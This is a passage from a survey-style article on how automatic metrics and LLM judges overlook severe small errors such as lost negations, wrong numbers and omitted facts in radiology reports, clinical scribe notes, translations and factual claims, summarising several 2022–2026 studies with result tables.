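| Only a request to revise | 87% | 98 | 56 |
| Complaints from a judge with the instructions | 88% | | |
| A correct list of failed requirements | 90% | | |

With feedback from the judge without the instructions, the model fixed no more requirements than when it was simply asked to revise, but it broke about six times as many. Of the 331 requirements it broke, 185 were ones the judge had wrongly criticized, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons. In a smaller test with three rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68%.

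This was an extreme case, because the judge saw only the response, without the user's request or the requirements. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request with the requirements removed, as might happen when a developer puts them in a separate hidden prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On factual questions, the judge saw the question but not the supporting text, and the share of correct answers fell from 77% to 73%. Merely asking for a revision lowered it to 74%, so most of the loss may come from revision itself.

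On arithmetic problems, asking for a revision with no further feedback lowered the share of correct solutions the most, from 88% to 69%. Revisions based on Gemini's complaints lowered it slightly, to 86%, even when Gemini could see the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with the same information, and its complaints improved results on instructions, factual questions and arithmetic. A developer who wants to use a judge's complaints to guide revisions would therefore need to test that particular judge's complaints, including how often it objects to correct text.

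None of these revision tests planted a lost negation or a wrong dose, but they suggest that asking a judge to correct such errors without the source could be risky, since it might change a correct but unusual figure. Testing this would require running the same revision on flawed texts and their correct versions, and counting the severe errors it removes and introduces.

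## Tests on radiology reports and clinical notes

Medicine gives the clearest evidence on severity because physicians can judge which differences between two texts would change a patient's care. If a report omits the "no" from "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs), a doctor may order tests or treatment for fluid that isn't there. Rewording the phrase as "no definite pleural effusion" should not affect the patient's care. The same distinction applies to measurements, as in the earlier example of an 8 cm tumour reported as 4 cm.

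### Harmful and harmless changes to X-ray reports

For ReEvalMed, Li and colleagues made 400 pairs of chest X-ray reports. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite real reports, changing one aspect at a time, such as a negation, a measurement or the location of a finding. Half of the rewrites contain a clinically significant error and the other half a harmless variation. Experienced clinicians reviewed every pair.

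Seven of the nine metrics that Li and colleagues tested scored harmful rewrites higher on average than harmless ones, the reverse of what a good metric would do. BLEU, for example, averaged 78 out of 100 on harmful rewrites and 42 on harmless ones. The table gives the averages for five metrics on three kinds of change, with the harmful rewrites first. Each average covers only ten pairs.

| Metric | Negation | Size or distance | Location |
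|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 83 / 25 | 92 / 49 | 88 / 57 |
| BERTScore | 98 / 89 | 99 / 94 | 99 / 95 |
| AlignScore | 79 / 61 | 78 / 26 | 51 / 89 |
| CheXbert | 69 / 84 | 94 / 95 | 100 / 95 |
| GREEN | 81 / 83 | 84 / 90 | 67 / 78 |

CheXbert extracts 14 diagnostic labels from each report and checks whether they match, so its score falls only when an error changes a label. Turning "no pneumothorax" into "pneumothorax" does, but moving broken ribs from the left side to the right doesn't, so a report that would have a doctor examine the wrong side of the chest can still get a perfect score. AlignScore, which estimates whether one text supports another, penalised wrong locations heavily but gave harmful changes of size much higher scores than harmless ones. The location errors include wrong lobes of the lung as well as wrong sides, and Li and colleagues don't report left–right swaps separately.

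Li and colleagues built the pairs in a way that makes some of these metrics look worse than they are. They kept most of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs so that the error would be the main difference. In the harmless pairs, they often kept only the altered part, so that a metric couldn't do well just because everything else matched. The harmful pairs therefore share much more text, so metrics that reward shared wording tend to score them higher.

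A later study of the same pairs, *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), shows how large this effect is. For each metric, the study set a threshold and counted rewrites that scored below it as harmful. With the best balanced threshold, BLEU classified 19% of the harmful pairs and 19% of the harmless ones correctly. Reversing its classifications would raise both figures to 81%, above the 75.0% and 80.5% for CRIMSON, a language model trained to grade errors in radiology reports, which had the best average of the 11 metrics. BLEU's 19% is mostly a product of the test's design, because the amount of shared text is almost enough to tell harmful pairs from harmless ones.

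Li and colleagues also ran a test in which they made the errors in four reports progressively more severe. Every metric's average score rose between minor factual errors and a single clinically significant one, and again between several significant errors and an outright contradiction. At both steps, the more serious errors had changed less of the text. Four reports are too few for precise figures, but the metrics all moved in the same direction.

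### LLM judges that flag too much

Lu and colleagues also gave the 400 pairs to eight LLM judges. Each judge compared the rewritten report with the original, listed the differences and graded each one as critical, significant or insignificant. The pair counted as harmful if the judge listed at least one critical or significant difference. In a second version, the judge first listed the differences and then graded them one by one in separate calls. Some of the results were (in percent):

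| Judge | Harmful errors caught | Harmless changes accepted | Caught, two steps | Accepted, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5 | 64.0 | 97.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5 | 8.0 | 95.5 | 9.0 |

When grading in one step, seven of the eight judges caught more than 90% of the harmful errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted more than two-thirds of the harmless changes. Qwen3-8B labeled nearly every change harmful. Grading in two steps made GPT-5.1 more lenient and Claude stricter, and Lu and colleagues conclude that the second step mostly reduces one kind of mistake while increasing the other.

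The figures for tolerance may be slightly too low. The scoring rule gave a judge credit on a harmless pair only if it listed at least one insignificant difference and nothing worse, so a judge that sensibly reported no differences would get no credit.

Lu and colleagues don't give accuracy separately for negation, size and location, but minimums can be worked out from the totals. The 200 harmful pairs include ten on negation, ten on size or distance and 30 on location. In one step, GPT-5.1 missed only three of the 200, so it must have caught at least seven of the negation errors, seven of the size or distance errors and 27 of the location errors. This is far better than the older metrics, but such a judge also flags too many harmless rewordings.

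How often that happens depends on the text. On 50 new pairs made from shorter, simpler X-ray reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes, and Qwen3-8B accepted 76% of the harmless changes, up from 8% on the first set. In both sets, the judge had a correct report to compare with, which a hospital checking a newly drafted report would not have.

### Facts missing from clinical notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether an LLM judge given the transcript can tell when a note omits something, such as an allergy to an antibiotic. They built 500 pairs of notes. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacks a fact that the other note contains, and in the remaining 202 it has an added or altered fact.

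The pairs were hard to make. Public collections of consultations include notes written by clinicians, but when Fox and colleagues had language models audit 98 of these notes, every one differed materially from its transcript. They therefore had a model extract the facts from each transcript, had other models check the list, and repaired the note to match it. Deleting a fact was also difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed a check by further models. Of the 293 omissions used in the final tests, 150 removed the fact completely, 86 left a fragment, and 57 left the fact stated elsewhere in the note.

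The eight judge designs came from three choices. The judge checked either that the transcript supports everything in the note, or also that nothing important is missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It judged each note once, or eight times with the answers averaged. One model from the GPT family did all the judging, without any reasoning before its answer. Four of the designs performed as follows:

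| Design | Paired accuracy, added or altered facts | Paired accuracy, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 94% | 58% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

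Across all eight designs, paired accuracy was 79% to 94% on added or altered facts and 50% to 63% on omissions. The last two columns show the results when the judge saw a single note instead of a pair. When asked about completeness, the yes/no judge flagged far more of the incomplete notes, but also nearly a third of the complete ones. None of the eight designs reliably separated complete from incomplete notes at a false-alarm rate of 10% or less.

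The best design ordered 68% of pairs correctly when the missing fact was critical and 57% when it was peripheral. Whether the fact was missing from the whole note made a larger difference. Paired accuracy was 69% when it was and 53% when the note still stated the fact elsewhere. A note of the latter kind can still be deficient, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor looking up the examination findings, for example, might not see it.

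The near-chance results depend partly on the judge and its settings. When Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a Gemini model, the gap remained. The designs scored 95% and 96% on added or altered facts, but 55% and 68% on omissions. However, the better design detected about 20% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate between 1% and 4%, which no design had achieved with the first model. On a subset of the pairs, letting the first model reason at length before scoring raised the paired accuracy of a plain prompt on omissions from 57% to 67%.

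The radiology results differ from these results, probably because the judges had different material to compare. At least 40 of the harmful pairs in ReEvalMed are omissions, and GPT-5.1 missed only three harmful pairs in total, so it caught at least 37 of the omissions. Lu and colleagues gave the judges the original report, which has the same form as the rewrite and contains the missing finding, and told them to list every difference. A good clinical note leaves out most of the long conversation in the transcript, so the judge has to decide which of the many absent details should have been included. An open question about completeness doesn't specify which details to check.

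People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of planted factual errors. This is only weak evidence that the gap is specific to machines, because the task was different and the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

### Listing the facts first

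Fox and colleagues then gave the judge a list of facts to look for. One model call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. A second step drops weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. This detected 24.6% of the omissions, and 39.7% of the critical ones, with 2.7% false alarms.

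The final rule, which flags a note if any critical fact is missing, matters as much as the list. The share of facts that a note covers is a weaker signal, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes it. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%. On the subset of pairs that Fox and colleagues had set aside for testing, the final rule detected 20.6% of the omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. A threshold on the share of facts covered detected 7.6% at the same false alarm rate, using the same verdicts.

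A single prompt written by an automatic prompt optimiser did even better. It instructed the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The prompt was of little use unless the judge used reasoning. A judge that used reasoning gave most of the complete notes a perfect 10, so Fox and colleagues flagged any note that scored lower in at least two of three runs. This method detected 36.9% of all omissions and 58.9% of critical ones, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. It cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline.

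Listing the facts may not be what improved the single prompt, because the plain prompt reached the same paired accuracy on omissions, 67%, when it was allowed as much reasoning. Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt's scores would then also support a usable threshold. The evidence is better for checking facts one at a time. Without reasoning, a judge given the pipeline's list reached a paired accuracy of 79% when it gave a verdict on each fact, compared with 63% when it gave only one overall score.

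The pipeline's coverage score correctly ordered only 66% of the pairs with added or altered facts, because inventing a finding doesn't remove any of the facts on the list. The single prompt ordered 98% correctly. A hospital using the pipeline would need a second judge for those errors. Both methods missed nearly all of the 57 cases in which the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The pipeline flagged none of them and the single prompt flagged four.

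The severity grades are also uncertain. A physician coauthor regraded ten facts that the pipeline had called critical, without knowing its grades, and rated only one as critical. After a second look with more context, the physician rated six as critical. The physician considered all ten clinically important, even those graded below critical.

### The same judges on real scribe notes

The tests so far used notes with one deliberate flaw. To see what happens with ordinary output, Fox, Markham and colleagues used notes from *One note in three* (2026), their audit of three commercial scribes. For the audit, they ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations, none with real patients, through the products. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the surviving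 errors concerned allergies and medicines, and some notes of telephone calls described a physical examination that could not have taken place.

The judges then assessed 87 notes with a confirmed omission and 174 in which the audit had found nothing wrong, using the same thresholds as before.

| Judge | Built pairs: detected / false alarms | Real notes: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% / 6.5% | 29.9% / 9.8% |
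| Pipeline | 24.6% / 2.7% | 51.7% / 22.4% |
| Single prompt that lists facts | 36.9% / 6.2% | 85.1% / 44.2% |

Detection rose for all three judges, but so did false alarms, and the single prompt now flagged almost half of the notes that were supposed to be sound. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per note in the built set.

With a stricter threshold, the single prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. It still does better than the best of the eight designs, but mainly because it has half the false alarms; the detection rates are now almost equal. Fox and colleagues chose the new threshold on the same notes they used to test it, which tends to make the result look better. In about three-quarters of the notes that the pipeline correctly flagged, it named the omission that the audit had confirmed,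 according to a rough comparison of the wording.

Some of the false alarms may have been correct. The audit counted only errors that survived a hostile review, and its count depends heavily on the reviewers' instructions. Fox and colleagues found that the same model, given the same evidence on one sample of candidate errors, confirmed 9.3% under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on the standard. A note that passed the strict review could easily lack something a doctor would want.

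Fox, the lead author of both studies, and the other authors work for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. They designed the pipeline they recommend and have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary judges fail. But they released the pairs, prompts and judgements, and they also tested the judge from Composo's own product. It did no better than the rest, with a paired accuracy of 52% on omissions and 89% on added or altered facts. No physician outside the group has checked whether the omissions in the built pairs would count as failures in practice.

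### The same verdict on both notes

The MEDEC dataset provides outside evidence on added and altered facts. Physicians with no connection to Composo labelled its clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. All the errors are substitutions, so the dataset can't test omissions. It also has no transcripts, so a judge has to recognise errors from medical knowledge. Fox and colleagues ran the best of their eight designs on 300 of the texts. Its paired accuracy was 83%, and on single texts it detected 51.3% of the errors at a 10% false-alarm rate.

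A study published in the same month seems to have found the reverse. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 openly available models on pairs of notes that differ by one sentence. The pairs came from MEDEC and three similar datasets in English, Chinese and Japanese. In one pair, the correct note names one species of bacteria as the cause of an infection and the flawed note names another. The models judged each note separately, answering yes or no when asked whether it contained an error. Thirteen of the 15 did worse on pairs than random guessing would.

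The result depends on how Zhang and Beheshti compute their pair score. A model succeeds on a pair only if it flags the flawed note and also clears the correct one. For N pairs,

pair score = (number of pairs with the flawed note flagged and the correct note cleared) / N.

A model that labeled each note by coin toss would succeed on a quarter of the pairs. A model that flagged every note would succeed on none, yet on a balanced set it would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 0.67. A model can therefore have a respectable F1 and a very poor pair score. On the MEDEC pairs, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest pair scores, between 4.5% and 5.9%.

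This pair score is much stricter than paired accuracy, which gives half a point when the two notes get the same verdict. With yes/no answers, paired accuracy equals the average of two rates, the share of flawed notes flagged and the share of correct notes cleared:

| Model | Flawed notes flagged | Correct notes cleared | Paired accuracy (approximate) | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 60% | 28.0% |
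| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.6% | 51.4% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 53% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 51% | 4.6% |

By this calculation, all 15 models have a paired accuracy between about 50% and 60%. A pair score below 25% therefore usually means that a model gives both notes the same answer, not that it tends to prefer the flawed one. This happens more often than the separate rates would suggest. If Qwen 3 32B's verdicts on the two notes were independent, its pair score would be about 0.694 × 0.514, or 36%, but it was only 28%. The two notes differ by only one sentence, so a model tends to give them the same verdict.

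Most of the remaining conflict with the Composo result comes from the choice of models. Zhang and Beheshti focused on models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because hospitals can run these without sending patient data to an outside company. The one commercial model they tried on the MEDEC pairs, GPT-5 mini, had a pair score of 42.3%. A judge that detects 51.3% of errors with 10% false alarms can't have a pair score above 51.3%, and would have about 46% if its verdicts were independent. So the commercial models in the two studies performed similarly, and the alarming headline result applies to smaller open models that answer yes or no.

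Those smaller models could often find the sentence that needed checking but couldn't tell which version of it was right. Zhang and Beheshti asked the models for the evidence behind each verdict and examined the MEDEC pairs in which a model had flagged both notes. In 70% of these pairs, on average, the model had quoted the sentence with the error from the flawed note. In 38%, it had also quoted the matching sentence from the correct note and called it wrong.

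The models' tendency to answer yes or no also changed with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3 8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones, although the Japanese set contains more flawed notes. Llama 3.1 70B's pair score on one English set ranged from 9% to 45% across four combinations of prompt and sampling method. A hospital that tested such a model in one language with one prompt would learn little about how it behaves in another language or with another prompt.

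### Agreement with physicians, without their caution

LLM judges look much better in a test of short answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) describes MedQADE, for which five language models answered 3,800 flashcard questions that German medical students use to prepare for their state examination. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. Nine LLM judges then marked the same answers with the same three options.

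Philipp and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On 200 questions that all ten physicians had marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. A single physician compared with the majority of the other nine averaged 0.709. The judge agreed with the majority on 87.8% of answers, and the average physician did so on 88.3%.

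The model judges rarely abstained. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine model judges abstained on about 0.5% or less, and most abstained little or no more often on harder questions. A language model may need to abstain less often than a neurologist judging an answer about skin disease, but Gemini 3 Flash gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers and disagreed with the majority on about one in eight.

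The comparison is also slightly unfair to the judges. Philipp and colleagues excluded abstentions when they calculated agreement, so each physician's figure covers only the answers that he or she felt able to mark, while a judge that never abstains is also scored on the difficult ones. However, four of the five models that had also written answers marked their own more generously than unrelated models did, by 8 to 16 percentage points.

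Near-physician agreement on MedQADE is compatible with near-chance results on omissions. A flashcard answer is short and has one main point, so a judge has little text to check and no long transcript to compare it with. The physicians also used the same label, "incorrect", for dangerous errors, trivial errors and answers that were too vague. The agreement figures therefore don't show how many of the judge's mistakes would have mattered to a patient.

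## Why the errors go unseen, and whether targeted training data helps

Lenient training labels are one possible reason why evaluators overlook small severe errors. An evaluator trained on labels like those in MedQADE would be unlikely to learn that a wrong dose is worse than a vague answer. Another possible reason is that the training data contains too few of these errors, such as wrong years, for the evaluator to learn that they matter. The problem could also lie in the pretrained language model underneath the evaluator. If that model gives nearly the same vector to "the bridge closed in 1970" and "the bridge closed in 1980", the layers that turn vectors into scores receive little information about the difference.

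These explanations lead to different predictions. If rarity is the cause, adding a moderate number of examples should fix the problem. If the labels are the cause, the size of the penalty should matter more than the number of examples, and relabelling the errors already in the data should help even if no new ones are added. If the representations are the cause, retraining should only partly fix the problem, other programs that use similar vectors should miss the same kinds of errors, and giving the evaluator the exact wording by another route should help. All three explanations could be partly true. Most retraining experiments add examples and set a penalty at the same time, so they don't separate the effect of rarity from that of lenient labels very well.

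One result in an earlier section is slight evidence against the labels being the cause. The COMET model trained on experts' error annotations chose more wrong numbers than the one trained on overall ratings, which mostly come from non-experts. Experts should penalise wrong numbers more consistently, so the opposite result would be expected. But expert ratings are scarce and cover few languages, which alone could explain the difference.

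### Opposite statements with similar vectors

Many search programs use embeddings much like those in neural metrics, so they offer a test of the representations. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors and ranks the documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. BM25, an older method, scores each document by which of the query's words it contains, giving more weight to rare words.

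*Coverage Under Contradiction* (Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared BM25 with two dense retrievers, Qwen3 and Jina. Llama 3.3 70B edited documents so that each one contradicted a claim it had supported, which gave about 63,000 pairs of original and edited documents. In one pair, "will return to normal" became "often remains elevated" in a statement about a child's white blood cell count after an infection. When the edit changed less than 2% of a document's characters, BM25 scored the original higher in 83.9% of pairs. Qwen3 did so in 58.1% and Jina in 56.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance, and the scores each dense retriever gave the two versions typically differed by 0.01 or less.

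This fits the idea that embeddings place opposite statements close together, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. BM25 doesn't represent meaning, so its preference for the original can only come from word counts and document length, and its 84% doesn't show that it handles negation. It is also unclear whether a retriever should prefer the original, since someone who asks about blood counts after an infection needs both documents if both are in the collection. And an edit to 2% of a document might barely move its vector, whatever the edit was about. Comparing against harmless edits of the same size would settle this, but the benchmark has none.

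Some of the pairs are also imperfect. Two annotators checked 120 of them. One judged that the edited document no longer supported the original claim in 88% of the pairs, while the other put the figure at only 58%.

Tests on single sentences give more direct evidence. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, used the edits in *DEMETR* (2022) to measure how much a common sentence-embedding model lowers its similarity score when a translation contains an error. The score fell by 0.98 for an unrelated translation, 0.14 for a reversed negation, 0.02 for a missing full stop at the end of the sentence, and 0.01 for a wrong number.

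Anschütz and colleagues then trained the same model to push negated sentences away from their originals. The drop in score for a reversed negation grew to 0.65, and the drop for an antonym grew from 0.07 to 0.24, so training can move the embeddings of opposites further apart. A wrong number still lowered the score by only 0.02.

The training also made retrieval worse. On a standard set of embedding tasks, the retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 36.1, while classification rose from 65.1 to 70.8. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that the training did no harm to general quality because the overall average dropped by less than two points, but the individual retrieval scores are evidence against this. Two of the largest drops were on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, and SciFact, where the program must find papers that support or contradict a claim. Both tasks need opposites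 to be close together. This can't fully explain the decline, because the score on a set of ordinary questions about finance also fell, from 50.0 to 26.9. Still, general-purpose embeddings may ignore negation partly because, for much of what people use them for, the topic matters more than whether a sentence affirms or denies something.

### Retraining COMET on wrong numbers

After finding that COMET can miss wrong numbers, Amrhein and Sennrich tested whether such errors were too rare in its training data. They took German–English translations from that data, in both directions, and altered one number or name in each, for example by adding, deleting or replacing a digit. They added about 61,000 of these altered translations to the 640,000 originals, giving each the human score of its original minus a fixed penalty. They trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations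 of the human ratings.

With the 0.2 penalty, the retrained COMET was slightly more sensitive to wrong numbers and names, though still much less sensitive to them than to wrong nouns. The 0.5 penalty narrowed the gap further. With 0.8, several kinds of changes to numbers and names lowered the score more than the same changes to nouns, but replacing one digit with another still lowered it much less. Overall agreement with people on ranking translation systems stayed within 0.006 of the original model's.

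The improvement carried over only partly to choosing among 100 sampled translations. The table gives the F1 for matching the numbers in the source.

| Method | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, original | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| COMET, retrained (0.8) | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| Beam search, no selection | 95.9 | 95.7 |

Amrhein and Sennrich say that the retrained model still can't beat the word-overlap scores. This holds for translation into German but is slightly too harsh for translation into English, where the model beat chrF++.

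Rarity alone doesn't explain these results well. The altered copies made up nearly a tenth of the training data, and adding more brought no improvement. The penalty mattered a great deal, as the labels explanation predicts. But the researchers chose the penalties themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much human raters had deducted for wrong numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich left that question for later work. Answering it would take fairly little work, since a program can find rated translations with mismatched numbers and compare their scores with those of similar translations without mismatches.

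Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that COMET's underlying language model learned very similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, and that later training has trouble undoing this. The errors that survived fit this explanation, because turning 1970 into 1980 leaves a number of the same form that could appear in the same places, while adding or deleting a digit changes the number's length.

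### Larger errors are easier to teach

This kind of training worked much better for gross errors in Google's *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers added artificial examples of several faults that the previous version often missed. In the last stage of training, they needed only about one example of each fault for every 5,000 ordinary examples. Accuracy at scoring a sound translation above one with a large part missing rose from 68.75% to 96.25%. For fluent text unrelated to the source, it rose from 81% to 99%. For doubled translations, it rose from 88% to 94%, although the training examples didn't include that fault.

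Missing punctuation hardly moved, from 83.7% to 85.0%, although the training examples did include it. The way MetricX learns may explain this. Its scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, and training minimises

loss = (predicted score − label)².

Juraska and colleagues labelled a missing punctuation mark 1 and an unrelated translation 25. If the metric overlooks both and predicts 0, the squared-error loss is 1 for the punctuation and 625 for the unrelated translation, and the gradient on the prediction is 25 times larger for the latter. The usual human scheme deducts 5 points for a major error, so an overlooked wrong dose labelled 5 would add 25 to the loss, more than the missing punctuation mark but only a twenty-fifth of what the unrelated translation adds.

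The training examples contained no reversed negations, wrong numbers or swapped names, so it is not surprising that a version of MetricX-24 deducted so little for a reversed negation in later tests by Kim and colleagues. The omissions in the training examples were large, either a whole sentence or between 20% and 80% of the words, so they are poor examples of a short omission such as a missing allergy warning.

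### More realistic errors, or a list of mismatched words

Random digits make crude training examples. *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation* (Alves, Rei and colleagues, 2022) describes SMAUG, a program that generates more plausible errors. To change a number, it blanks the number out, fills the gap using a language model, and discards the result if the number is unchanged. For names, it also requires the new version to differ by several characters, so that a changed accent doesn't count as an error. To reverse a meaning, it blanks out a verb, rewrites that part using a model trained on negation, and keeps the sentence only if another model classifies it as contradicting the original. Alves and colleagues still had to check the sentences by hand before using them as a test set.

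In *BLEU Meets COMET*, Glushkova, Zerva and Martins (2023) retrained COMET on data that included SMAUG's wrong names and numbers, which made up 40% of the total. They compared this with versions of COMET that received more information about the wording. One received the BLEU and chrF scores as extra inputs. Another received a tag for each piece of the translation, "OK" if it matched the reference and "BAD" if it didn't. If the embeddings blur the difference between two numbers, such a tag should restore it.

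| Version of COMET | Agreement with people | DEMETR, critical errors | DEMETR, minor errors | ACES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.321 | 95.8% | 92.2% | 0.196 |
| With SMAUG's errors | 0.322 | 95.5% | 92.1% | 0.263 |
| With BLEU and chrF scores | 0.323 | 97.0% | 94.6% | 0.164 |
| With word tags | 0.334 | 96.5% | 96.4% | 0.198 |

The DEMETR columns give paired accuracy, and the ACES column gives the Kendall-like score. The tags did best overall on DEMETR, where the two translations differ in a single edit. On ACES, where a good translation may use different words, the tags made almost no difference and the altered training data did best. A tag marks a harmless synonym "BAD" just as it marks a wrong number, so it helps most when the error is the only difference.

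The tags also raised accuracy on minor errors by 4 points and on critical errors by less than 1. Accuracy on critical errors had less room to improve, but the comparison suggests that COMET was missing some information about exact wording and that this information doesn't indicate which differences matter. Glushkova and colleagues propose combining the tags with altered training data. This seems sensible because each helped on the test where the other did little.

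### NegBLEURT

Anschütz and colleagues also built a metric specifically for negation. They trained a very small version of BLEURT, which compares a text with a reference, on about 62,000 pairs of sentences. Most of the pairs came from their own collection, and the rest were human-rated translations. Half of the collection was negated sentences labelled 0, and half was paraphrases labelled 1. The paraphrases matter because a metric trained only on negated sentences could learn to give every changed sentence a low score.

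The resulting metric, NegBLEURT, is far more sensitive to negation than BLEURT-20, the standard version. These are the falls in score on DEMETR:

| Error | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Misspelled word | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Words in random order | 0.46 | 0.05 |

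The gain on antonyms is encouraging because most of the training pairs that Anschütz and colleagues describe as negations add or remove a word like "not". But NegBLEURT deducts three times as much for a misspelling as for a wrong number, and it almost ignores scrambled word order. It started from a much smaller model than BLEURT-20, which may explain some of these weaknesses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

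Anschütz and colleagues then left out one part of the data at a time to see which part helped most. Without 281 examples from a negation benchmark, the fall in score for a reversed negation shrank from 0.93 to 0.74, which they call remarkable for such a small set. This change may be mostly chance, since differences of this size could easily arise from training the same model twice. Leaving out the same examples, less than half a percent of the data, also tripled the fall for a missing noun, from 0.10 to 0.30, for no obvious reason.

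### Wrong numbers in factual claims

Language models used as judges may have an advantage here because they read both texts together and can compare a number in one directly with a number in the other. COMET and dense retrievers compress each text into a separate vector and then compare the vectors. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested how well language models notice a changed number and how much training helps. They gave the models real claims from fact-checking sites, each with a passage of evidence, and asked whether the claim was true.

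They altered the numbers in true claims in six ways, each meant to make the claim false. The table gives the percentage of altered claims that each model labeled false. The last three columns are versions of one open model, Qwen3 8B.

| Change | GPT-5.4 Pro | Untrained | Trained on ordinary claims | Trained on altered claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number with "about" | 92.7 | 85.1 | 8.6 | 95.7 |
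| Wrong number in words | 86.1 | 69.6 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| Wrong range | 93.4 | 82.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 |
| Random number | 90.1 | 87.0 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Minus sign added | 39.2 | 27.3 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
| Number replaced by "####" | 17.0 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| All changes | 74.0 | 62.8 | 8.7 | 97.7 |

The headline comparison, 97.7% for a small trained model against 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, exaggerates the difference on wrong numbers. About three-quarters of GPT-5.4 Pro's misses were on claims with hidden numbers or added minus signs. A claim that unemployment stood at "####" isn't really false, because it states no figure. Aarnes and Setty decided to count such claims as false, and the small model learned that rule in training, but GPT-5.4 Pro had no access to it. The minus-sign claims are odd too, since "earnings was -5%" could pass for a typing error, and there are only 52 of them. On the other four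 types of change combined, GPT-5.4 Pro caught about 90% and the trained model 97%.

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), the forerunner of this study, supports that reading. GPT-5 caught 19.7% of the hidden numbers there, and the newer GPT-5.4 Pro did no better. A better grasp of numbers wouldn't help with a rule that the prompt doesn't mention. When *NumPert* added an example of each change to the prompt, Qwen3 32B's accuracy on hidden numbers rose from 16% to 68%. The model also became more likely to reject claims in general, and its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell from 84% to 79%.

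The column for ordinary claims is the most informative about causes. Training on real claims without any altered ones raised accuracy on unaltered true claims from 86% to 96%, but the trained model accepted more than nine in ten altered claims. The untrained model had rejected most of them. Aarnes and Setty infer that the model learned to recognize what a true claim looks like and stopped checking claims against the evidence. The training data contained no claims that looked right but had a wrong number, so training did not require the check. This is a form of the rarity explanation, except that training on ordinary data also removed an ability the model already had.

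The experiment also limits how far representations can be blamed for the missed errors. Even the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, caught 88% of the altered claims after training, so telling numbers apart doesn't require a large model. Adjusting weights throughout the model worked far better than training only a short sequence of vectors placed in front of the text, which reached 36%. Aarnes and Setty interpret this as evidence that the model's internal processing of numbers has to change. But they did not tune the settings for the weaker method, so its low score is only weak evidence for that.

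### Harmless changes and unfamiliar ones

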